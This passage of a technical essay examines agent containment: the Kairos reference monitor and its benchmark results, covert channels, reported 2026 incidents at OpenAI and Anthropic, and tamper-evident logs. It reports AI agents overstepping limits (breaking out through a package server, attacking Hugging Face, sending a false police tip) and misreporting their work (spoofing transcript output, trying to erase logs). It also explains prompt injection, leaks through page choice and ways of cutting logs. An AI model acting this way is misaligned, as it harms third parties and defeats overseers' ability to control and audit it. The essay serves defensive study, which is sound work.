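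Holding actions back doesn't help when the program needs each result before it can take its next step. Ligatti and colleagues proved that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if it must pass on each valid action immediately and the program can attempt any sequence of actions. In an example they gave later, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and only then send or block the email. Page fetches in Kairos have the same problem. So does the payment if the ledger entry must contain the bank's transaction number, because the monitor must then allow or block the payment with no guarantee that the entry will follow.

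A monitor that can only stop the agent also can't enforce deadlines. Schneider points out that time passes whether or not the program is running, so stopping it can't prevent a deadline from expiring. For example, containment can't make the agent pay a supplier by Friday, though it can keep the agent from paying the wrong one.

### A contained agent can still misuse its access

A fraudster sends the company an invoice that looks like the paper supplier's but lists the fraudster's account number. The agent pays it through the proper connector, and the monitor releases the request. The fraudster receives the money even though all three guarantees have held.

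Hempel and colleagues therefore separate confinement from authorization. Confinement means that effects leave only through the monitor and only after it releases them. Authorization concerns which effects the monitor should release. Security engineers call an agent that pays the fraudster a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority to serve somebody who has none.

In Kairos, the operator writes a policy that declares which sources to trust, which data is sensitive and which destinations may receive it. The monitor refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the payee's account number in a payment, come from a trusted source, and if the destination may receive any sensitive data in it. It defers everything else to a decision oracle, which was a language model in Hempel and colleagues' tests but could be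 a person. The oracle compares the effect with the user's task, then releases or refuses the effect.

The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text to decide whether the value comes from a trusted source. It keeps a set T of values that the agent received from trusted sources. A value x passes if it matches a member of T, ignoring case and spaces. If the company declares its supplier register trusted, and the agent has read the supplier's record there, the supplier's real account number passes. The fraudster's invoice goes to the oracle because its account number isn't in T.

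This comparison doesn't let the monitor distinguish a proper payment from an injected instruction to pay a genuine supplier a second time, because both use a genuine account number. The search for sensitive data also misses a confidential price if the agent scrambles it before sending. Hempel and colleagues assume, for authorization only, that the agent may follow injected instructions completely but does not disguise values on purpose. If it does, they claim only confinement. This exclusion is serious if a model pursues its own goals, because it would have a strong reason to disguise what it sends.

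Placing the monitor at the boundary covers all effects, but it also makes authorization harder because the monitor has less information about what each effect means. A monitor inside the harness receives a call to a payment tool with a named field for the account, while one at the boundary receives a web request and must work out which of its values matters.

The oracle has to read the suspicious content, so an attacker can try to manipulate its answer. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting it decide only deferred effects, so that it can never override a refusal, and by treating a failed or unreadable answer as a refusal. They correctly leave the oracle out of the trusted base for confinement, because the three guarantees hold whatever it answers. But the claim that the agent makes no unauthorised payments depends on trusting the oracle, the policy and the person who wrote the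 policy.

### What the evaluation measured

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office applications. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. In each attack case, the attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. An April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 served as both agent and oracle. They compared Kairos with other systems, including Progent, which uses a language model to derive rules from the task and enforces them on tool calls, and CaMeL, which turns the task into a program and restricts where that program's data may go.

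| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred effect | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The percentages are averages over the four applications, and results varied between them. No attack on the banking or office tasks succeeded against Kairos, but 7.9% of those on the travel tasks did. The agent's apparent improvement from 82.7% to 85.1% is best read as no change, because it amounts to two or three tasks and each configuration was run only once.

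The strict setting in the last row, which refuses every deferred effect, halved the number of completed tasks without measurably reducing attacks. So on this benchmark the written policy stopped the attacks, and the oracle allowed legitimate work that the policy could not approve on its own.

AgentDojo's attacks use a fixed wording, which a real attacker would change after a failure. Hempel and colleagues therefore ran AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds. With a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, 8.8% of these attacks succeeded, compared with a published 52.4% for the undefended agent. Because the attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, Hempel and colleagues treat 8.8% as a lower bound on the success rate of adaptive attacks. The successful attacks were on tasks in which the user tells the agent to do what a document says, as when paying an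 invoice, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

Holding effects lowers the completion rate on longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent with Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

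None of these rates tests confinement, because the benchmarks' tools are objects in a program's memory and their effects have no boundary to cross. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event and passed it to the same policy and oracle code. The monitor released the attacks behind the 2.7%, so they did not get around it. No success rate, whether zero or 50%, would have shown whether the virtual machine has another way out. Refuting the confinement guarantee would take an effect in the outside world that the monitor never released.

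The speed measurements did use the real boundary. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each web request, very little compared with the time a model takes to reply. The oracle's calls to a language model added more overhead, increasing the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack.

### What permitted effects can leak

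Even with a working monitor and a sensible policy, an agent may be able to leak information through effects that look harmless. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this problem for a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a program that gives wrong answers at least leaves the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none.

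Some of the routes he lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others involve no visible message. On a system that stops two programs from using a file at the same time, the confined program can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. The owner's program tries to open the same file and notes whether the attempt fails. Two more files can keep the programs in step, which lets them exchange any amount of data. The confined program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program measures how much the machine slows down. This signal is noisy, but suitable coding can make it reliable as long as the confined program has any effect on the machine's speed.

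Lampson used the term covert channels for routes that nobody intended for passing information, such as the load on the machine. He distinguished them from legitimate channels that a program misuses, such as a customer's bill, where it can encode data in the amount. Kairos excludes covert channels from its guarantees. It has to, because it defines the observable sequence as effects and their order, so a signal in the processor's load never appears in it.

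An agent that reads the web hardly needs anything so exotic, because it can signal with its choice of page. Suppose the proxy permits 1,024 addresses and the agent may request any of them at any time. Each request is then a free choice among 1,024 possibilities, and carries

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

so 1,000 requests carry 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. That is about 200 words of text, and a 256-bit secret key would take only 26 requests. The receiver has to see which pages the agent chose, which is easy for whoever runs a website that hosts all of them. Every one of these requests goes to a permitted address and contains no sensitive text.

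The choice of address in n requests to a set of S addresses can carry at most n log₂ S bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same kind of bound to limit how fast an adversary could smuggle data out of a server that runs a language model. If the company allows 1,024 addresses, limiting requests is more effective than shortening the list, because halving the number of requests reduces the maximum leak as much as cutting the list to 32 addresses.

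Each request can carry ten bits if the agent can vary only the address. If the agent can also choose which second of a minute to send each request in, that adds at most 5.9 bits. If it can fill in a form on a listed site, a single request may carry megabytes.

No monitor can remove such leaks exactly by watching one run because, as Schneider explains, whether information flowed in that run depends on what would have happened in other runs. If the agent fetches page 7 after reading a confidential price, the request reveals something about the price only if a different price would have led the agent to a different page. The trace contains only the page it fetched. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all requests once the agent has read anything confidential, but the invoice agent could not work under that rule.

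Lampson's own remedy, which he called masking, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the invoice agent, the proxy could fetch all 1,024 pages every night and give the agent copies. The websites would then see the same requests whatever the agent had read, so the agent could not send them information through its choice of page. This would create much unnecessary traffic, and the pages could be up to a day old. Lampson recognised that enforcing such rules could take substantial resources, and suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could limit the channel's capacity instead, which would take fewer.

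*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, on the principle that claims about covert channels should state capacity as a number. Its monitor marks sensitive values when they enter and looks for them in what the agent sends out. It also keeps a running total of capacity, to limit what the agent could leak in encodings that the search does not recognise. The researchers measured the remaining capacity by attacking the monitor with a set of encoders, so the result depends on how good those encoders were. The limit of 10 bits per address holds regardless of the attacker's skill, but it covers only the choice of address.

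## Where did containment fail in 2026, and which trusted part failed?

Limits on leaks and the monitor's guarantees both hold only while the trusted parts work. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computers that the companies had meant to keep out of reach. They also submitted forms to real websites, which nobody had intended. Each case is easier to understand if we know which property the company claimed, which component that property depended on, whether anyone had treated that component as trusted, and who found the failure.

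### The package server at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test environment as a sandbox "separate from OpenAI's internal infrastructure and the public internet". The agents worked in containers with no direct internet connection, but they still needed to install software. OpenAI therefore let them use Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network and that fetched packages from outside.

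The claim therefore depended on the server relaying nothing but packages. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents from communicating with each other, which depended on the same server, Artifactory, because they all used it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by three researchers from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. As they understand it, Artifactory is not designed to isolate its users from each other.

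OpenAI depended on the server but did not protect it as a security boundary. Many research workloads shared one login to it. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the server, and around the same time an OpenAI team noticed some of this forbidden access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the server to pass messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after agents had made themselves administrators and their traffic had crashed it. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product.

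A second layer failed on 9 July, when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its attempt to connect to the internet, and it got out only through the package server. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board they had improvised on the package server, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

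On 19 July, agents in another run took over a host machine through a flaw in the Linux kernel, which would be on any list of the trusted parts. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

### A network that nobody had checked

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target in a test environment supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

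Containment depended on a network configuration that neither firm knew was wrong. Someone at either firm could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside web page. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped. The models needed no special skill to get out, and they broke into the real targets with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

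The false claim itself also caused harm, because Anthropic had repeated it to the models. In their written reasoning, the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but it continued and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

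Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware and, Anthropic believes, treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. The scanner was part of the company's own trusted base, and it acted on the agent's output.

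Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later, after searching far more of its records, described recklessness in the models, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when doing so could cause harm.

### Websites that the agents were allowed to use

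In October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, which it considers much less serious. This time the models were meant to have access to live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before a form's final submission, but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* adds that agents sent the US State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which the department never processed.

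The best-known case dates from 18 July. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model sent the police a false tip, written as if from someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

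The requests went to sites that the agents were allowed to visit, so no isolation boundary failed. Anthropic relied on the instructions and on the model to follow them sensibly, so the language model was the trusted component. Even perfect obedience would not have prevented the police tip. In the terms that Hempel and colleagues use for Kairos, authorization failed rather than confinement. A monitor at the boundary could have helped, but only if its policy held form submissions for a decision.

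One incident from the same disclosure was closer to a break-in. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there to finish its calculations. The trusted part that failed belonged to the university, which had no control over the test.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Event | First to notice | Records used | Delay |
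|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, 26 May | A team at OpenAI | OpenAI's own | Almost none, but OpenAI took the server offline only after 40 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own | About two days for Hugging Face to cut off access; nine days for OpenAI to link the attack to its agents |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July disclosures, April | Anthropic | Anthropic's transcripts | Roughly three to four months |
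| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic's transcripts | 72 days |

The last figure uses 28 September as the discovery date, which Search Engine Journal attributes to the police department. The department called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic's stored transcripts contained evidence of its incidents, but it had not searched them for such incidents. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. Philadelphia's police had a record of the tip, but their system had marked it as spam, and the model had left the name and contact fields blank. The record was enough to confirm later what had arrived and that it had gone no further, but not to show that an AI model had sent it.

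Hugging Face was the exception among the affected parties. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack, but identifying the attacker took both its records and OpenAI's. Hugging Face could see what the intruder was doing but not who was responsible, while OpenAI knew by 19 July that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also come across the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

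An earlier alert might not have changed much at OpenAI, because staff had already investigated one on 27 June and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI made this claim already knowing the details of the incident, and someone would still have had to act on the alert. The company has since told staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

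### Records that the agents altered

The agents had a reason to falsify their records, because they wrongly believed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. Researchers from METR and Redwood found that agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

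At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contain clear evidence of such false entries. All the examples the researchers saw were small tests. The true share is probably higher, because they had to search with an AI classifier that missed some known cases, and better forgeries would be harder to find. These are failures of accuracy rather than integrity, since the entries were already false when the recorder wrote them.

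The transcripts were also incomplete. When a container reset, its transcript lost the most recent activity, and some agents tried to cause resets to erase what they had just done. The researchers saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but they acknowledge that a successful attempt could have erased the evidence of itself. All their transcripts came from OpenAI, which supplied a fuller set after the researchers pointed out gaps in an earlier one.

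OpenAI reports that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. If this statement covers the July tests, it conflicts with METR's finding that agents altered outputs in the transcripts themselves. However, OpenAI makes the statement while discussing how the models behaved in training, so it may refer to different runs. The statement is also limited to the attempts that OpenAI noticed.

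Other records filled some of the gaps. A container reset did not erase the improvised message board, which still held more than 70,000 messages and files. But by the end of the period METR studied, agents had administrator access to the server that stored them, so the board was not a protected record either.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face worked from logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox it used during the attack, so it could establish much of what happened without waiting for OpenAI's transcripts. But these were still the agent's logs, and the fact that Hugging Face held them does not make their entries accurate. Hugging Face's evidence of which credentials the agent had taken was more independent, because it came from the company's own investigation.

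### Bad configuration or capable agents?

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues that badly built sandboxes are easy to leave and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome at OpenAI. He applies the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, which scores seven layers of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox). He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, meaning that software enforced it but an operator could reconfigure it, and its handling of credentials a 0 or 1. He admits that most of the scores can't be worked out from what the companies had made public.

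His scheme counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. By his own scores, OpenAI's network layer would have met that threshold, even though the agents got out through it. He also describes the proxy as a service running in the sandbox, whereas OpenAI describes it as a shared server outside the containers.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable agent makes every service it can reach part of the trusted base. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, comes close to this view in a post that Entrepreneur quotes: "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start." OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach and exploit shared services, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, because the company looks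 less careless if unprecedented agents caused the failure than if a shared login and an unpatched kernel did.

Anthropic's July incidents support the first view, because the connection was open and a much weaker model could have used it. Neither view explains the police tip, because even the best-configured virtual machine would have let the agent submit a form to a permitted site.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to attribute to a single failure. OpenAI made ordinary mistakes, and correcting them would have closed some routes. But its agents also found several previously unknown flaws in the package server, for which no patch could have existed yet. They were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt server came online.

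A small calculation separates the two influences. Suppose an agent can reach k services that are themselves connected to the internet, and has a chance p of finding a usable flaw in each. If the flaws are independent, then

P(at least one way out) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an invented example with ten services and a p of 0.05, the chance of a way out is 0.40. A more capable agent with a p of 0.3 raises it to 0.97. Cutting the ten services to two lowers these figures to 0.10 and 0.51. Configuration determines k, while the agent's capability determines p. Removing a service's own internet connection takes it out of k, however many flaws it contains.

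OpenAI could have done this by copying the packages that the agents needed onto a server with no outside connection. Agents might still have taken over that server and used it to exchange messages, but they could not have reached Hugging Face through it. The first view is therefore right that a better configuration would have closed this route. But a designer would choose that configuration only after assuming that an agent could take over the package server, and the second view is that people should make that assumption. The procedure for listing trusted parts leads to the same answer without a forecast of what agents can do, because the server belongs on the list if its failure could make the isolation claim false, and it could.

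After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research container service and required its workloads there to run in small virtual machines. In September, Green recounts, the company announced it was pausing further training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the service computers use to look up the address for a website's name, to reach an outside chatbot. DNS belongs on the list for the same reason as the package server, though few people would think of it as a way out.

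## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

A tamper-evident log lets a later reader detect changes made to entries after they were written, so it is useless if nobody checks. It cannot prevent those changes, because anyone who controls the disk can overwrite it. Nor can any way of storing entries correct ones that were false when written, such as the transcripts that OpenAI's agents got false output into while the recorder was still writing them.

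### Linking and signing the entries

Suppose the invoice company's log has five entries, r₁ to r₅:

1. The agent received invoice 118.
2. It fetched the supplier's web page.
3. It paid invoice 118, 1,840 euros.
4. It received invoice 120.
5. It paid invoice 120, 6,200 euros.

The recorder links them with a hash function H, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the recorder computes for each entry

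hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. The result is a hash chain, in which h₅ depends on all five entries and on their order.

An intruder who can write to the disk can also compute hashes, so the recorder signs each hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't make new ones. Readers need to get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could otherwise replace the key along with the signatures.

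A thief who steals the private key can still sign a false history. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a cheap way to protect the entries that a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. Its core is a key that changes with every entry:

tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ), Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

A MAC (message authentication code) is a tag that only someone with the key can compute. After each entry, the recorder derives the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 5 finds K₆ but cannot compute K₅ or any earlier key from it, so they cannot forge tags for the first five entries. The company keeps K₁ on another machine, where it can derive all the later keys and check the tags.

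Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, which is a problem when the reader is an outside auditor. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) therefore separates writing a log from verifying it, so that the public can check entries without being able to create them. The method still works only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes the entries, as Kelsey pointed out in a message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006).

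The remaining part is the anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept by someone outside the company's control. For now, suppose the company's auditor has a copy of h₅.

### Tampering with the five entries

An intruder changes 1,840 euros to 1,480 in entry 3. A reader who recomputes h₃ finds that it differs from the stored value. If the intruder has also recomputed h₃, h₄ and h₅, the chain is consistent again, and only the signatures or the anchor reveal the edit. An unsigned chain on a disk that the intruder controls therefore proves very little.

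If the intruder deletes entry 3 instead, the reader finds entry 4 following entry 2. The recorder computed h₄ from h₃, so h₄ doesn't match the value the reader computes from h₂ and r₄.

Cutting off entries 4 and 5 is easier to hide. The three remaining entries and their hashes and signatures are all genuine, and none of them refers to a later entry. Numbering the entries would not help, since 1, 2, 3 has no gap.

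The company could also rewrite its own log. It holds the private key, so it can change the amount in entry 3, recompute the chain and sign everything again. Evolving keys protect a log against a thief, but they don't prevent this if the company has kept K₁.

Finally, the company could keep two versions of the log. In entry 5, the version it shows its bank records a payment of 6,200 euros, and the version it shows the tax office records 2,600 euros. Each version passes every check on its own. If the bank and the tax office compare their signed hashes for entry 5, they discover the difference and can prove that someone with the company's key signed both.

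| Change | Does the hash chain alone expose it? | Do signatures? | Do evolving keys? | Does the anchor of h₅? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits entry 3 | Yes, unless the intruder recomputes the later hashes | Yes, unless the intruder has the key | Yes, even if the intruder steals the current key | Yes |
| An intruder deletes entry 3 | Yes, unless the intruder recomputes the later hashes | Yes, unless the intruder has the key | Yes, even if the intruder steals the current key | Yes |
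| An intruder cuts off entries 4 and 5 | No | No | Only if the recorder goes on writing, because its next key won't fit | Yes |
| The key holder rewrites the log | No | No | No, if the key holder kept K₁ | Yes |
| The key holder shows two readers different versions | Only if they compare hashes | Only if they compare hashes, which then prove who signed | Only if they compare hashes | Yes, if both check the same anchor |

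### Checking one entry in a long log

A hash chain is slow to check. An auditor who holds h₅ and wants to confirm entry 3 also needs every later entry to recompute the chain up to h₅. In a log of a million entries, confirming one entry requires half a million others on average.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree instead, in which each hash covers the two below it. Let aᵢ = H(rᵢ) be the hash of a single entry. For five entries, the tree is

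b₁₂ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₃₄ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄), c = H(b₁₂ ‖ b₃₄), R₅ = H(c ‖ a₅)

and the recorder signs the root, R₅. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: a₄, b₁₂ and a₅. The auditor hashes the entry to get a₃, combines it with a₄ to get b₃₄, then computes c and R₅, and compares the result with the signed root. This is an inclusion proof.

A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries, R₃ = H(b₁₂ ‖ a₃). The company now supplies b₁₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅. The auditor recomputes R₃ from the first two and R₅ from all four. If both match, the first three entries are still in the log, unchanged and in the same places.

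Both proofs need roughly log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries. For a million entries that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The auditor also doesn't have to see the rest of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype log for AI agents that uses this property. The log encrypts the content of each event under a separate key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the others private. But a small proof can only show that an entry is present. To confirm that the log has no entry for invoice 119, the auditor still has to go through all of it.

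### How much an anchor covers

An anchor covers only the entries that existed when somebody took it. If a log has n entries and the latest anchor covers the first a, someone can delete the last n − a entries without being detected.

Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested whether anchors reveal that a log has been shortened, using a recorder for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The log had 600 entries, with anchors taken at 200 and 400. When Zhou cut it to 350 entries, anyone holding the second anchor could detect the cut, because 350 entries can't reproduce a hash of 400. A cut to 550 passed every check because the last anchor covered only the first 400 entries. CATP's checker, which looks only at the local log, accepted both shortened logs.

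By default, CATP does not reveal that the end of a log is missing unless somebody has kept a signed receipt for one of the missing entries. Even with anchoring switched on, the released program only prepares the anchors, and the company has to add software that sends them to an outside party. If that software stops working, the agent keeps running and adding log entries that no outside party has an anchor for.

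Bindschaedler and colleagues send one hash to a public blockchain for each batch of log entries. They measured the computing this takes on a test network and estimated the price. With batches of 100, recording the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum itself or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry per second, each batch would take 100 seconds to fill. Batches of 1,000 would cut the lower price to 23 cents but leave up to 17 minutes of activity with no hash on the blockchain.

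Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth using only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. If they have agreed, they could use a timestamping service or a public log run by a third party. For a company's internal audits, storage that can't be overwritten is enough. The invoice company and its auditor have already chosen each other, so emailing the latest hash to the auditor would be enough.

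Whatever the medium, the company decides when to send an anchor, and a delay goes unnoticed unless someone is watching for it. An anchor contains none of the log's entries, so if the company loses the log or refuses to hand it over, the anchor proves only that a log existed. If the company runs two recorders and anchors both, anchoring doesn't protect against two versions of the log unless readers know which recorder counts.

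In a test of the prototype, the researchers edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last entry because no entry follows it. These attacks must have left the later hashes unchanged, because an attacker who recomputed an unsigned chain would have avoided detection every time. Merkle roots for batches of 100 caught the changes to the last entry too, but 10,000 entries fill exactly 100 batches, so that entry was already covered by a finished root. If the log had stopped halfway through a batch, changes to the last entry would presumably still have gone undetected. The researchers also made ten forked versions of the log. Only anchoring detected any of them, and it detected all ten.

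### Writing before and after the action

Whether an action is logged depends partly on when the recorder writes the entry. If it writes only after the action, a crash between the two leaves an effect with no entry. If it writes first, and the action proceeds only when the write succeeds, no action can go unlogged.

Commey (2026) built a system for coding agents on macOS that does both. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach files, programs and the network only by sending requests to a broker, which carries out the permitted ones itself. The paper's title, *Names Are Not Objects*, refers to a common flaw in other systems, which approve a name and then act on whatever the name leads to. For example, a file called config.txt may be a link to .env, where programmers often keep passwords. The broker follows the link first, decides whether to allow access to the file it finds, and checks that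 the file is still the same one when it opens it. It also logs which file it found, because an entry with only the requested name would not show an investigator that the agent had read .env.

Before performing an allowed operation, the broker adds an authorization record to a signed hash chain. Afterwards it adds a final record with the result. If it can't write the authorization record, it doesn't perform the operation. If it can't write the final record, it reports an audit failure, but it can't undo the operation's effect. The broker also records refused requests, which PunkGo doesn't do.

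Let A be the set of operations with an authorization record, E those that had an effect, and O those with a final record. While the broker works and no other route exists,

E ⊆ A and O ⊆ A

so the authorizations are a complete list of what the agent may have done. The operations in A but not in O are the uncertain ones.

Suppose the invoice company used such a broker, and the broker crashed while paying invoice 120. After the restart, the log contains an authorization for 6,200 euros but no result. The broker may have crashed before contacting the bank, after sending the instruction but before receiving an answer, or after receiving the answer but before recording it. The log is identical in all three cases. If the company pays again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing. Only this payment is in doubt, because the broker handles one request at a time.

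A power cut can do more damage than a crash of the broker. Operating systems hold newly written data in memory before writing it to disk, unless a program forces an immediate write, which is called syncing. Commey made syncing optional for the audit log and switched it off in the measurements. With syncing off, a power cut can erase the authorization record of an operation that has already taken effect, which makes E ⊆ A false. Commey therefore claims that the log is tamper-evident, but not that outcomes are crash-proof.

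The broker does not sync audit records to disk, for speed. Writing and signing a record took about 0.12 milliseconds without syncing. The broker does sync a separate list of used request numbers, which stops an agent from replaying an old request. The authentication step, which includes this sync, took about 3.6 of the 4.0 milliseconds for an empty request. Syncing both audit records would probably add a few milliseconds each, which is little compared with a model's response time.

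CATP syncs its record to disk before it permits a tool call. Zhou tested this with simulated storage errors but not with an actual power cut. An outcome can also be missing from the log when nothing has crashed, because CATP depends on the coding agent's harness to report that a tool call has finished. In the one test where Codex was allowed to edit a file, the file changed but Codex sent no such report, so the log contains the permission but no result.

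The guarantee that every effect has an authorization also depends on the sandbox. Commey ran ten attacks in which the agent's process ignored the broker and acted directly. None succeeded with the sandbox in place, but all ten did without it, including one that changed files without leaving a record and one that cut off the end of the audit log. Across all 74 attacks in the test, the complete system let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to review, while a list of permitted tools like those many agents use stopped only 8. The 2 successful attacks sent a secret key to a permitted address in disguised form, the sort of leak Lampson described. The complete system also lost some function, completing 4 of 7 ordinary programming workflows.

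### What a reader still has to trust

Commey's broker and its supporting code total 3,164 lines, not counting libraries. The trusted base also includes the macOS kernel and its sandbox, the person who writes the policy, and the person who reviews held requests. It does not include the agent or its harness.

The harness must be trusted, because CATP runs only when the harness calls it. The harness must report each tool call before carrying it out, and must not carry out a call that CATP refuses. Zhou also lists the operating system, the CATP program and the signing key as trusted. If any of these were compromised, the log could be incomplete or false while its hashes remained valid. The operating system could keep a tool call from reaching CATP, an altered CATP program could record false entries, and someone who stole the key could sign a replacement log. Anyone who can remove CATP's policy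 file must also be trusted, although Zhou does not list them, because CATP stays inactive and lets tool calls through when it finds no policy file.

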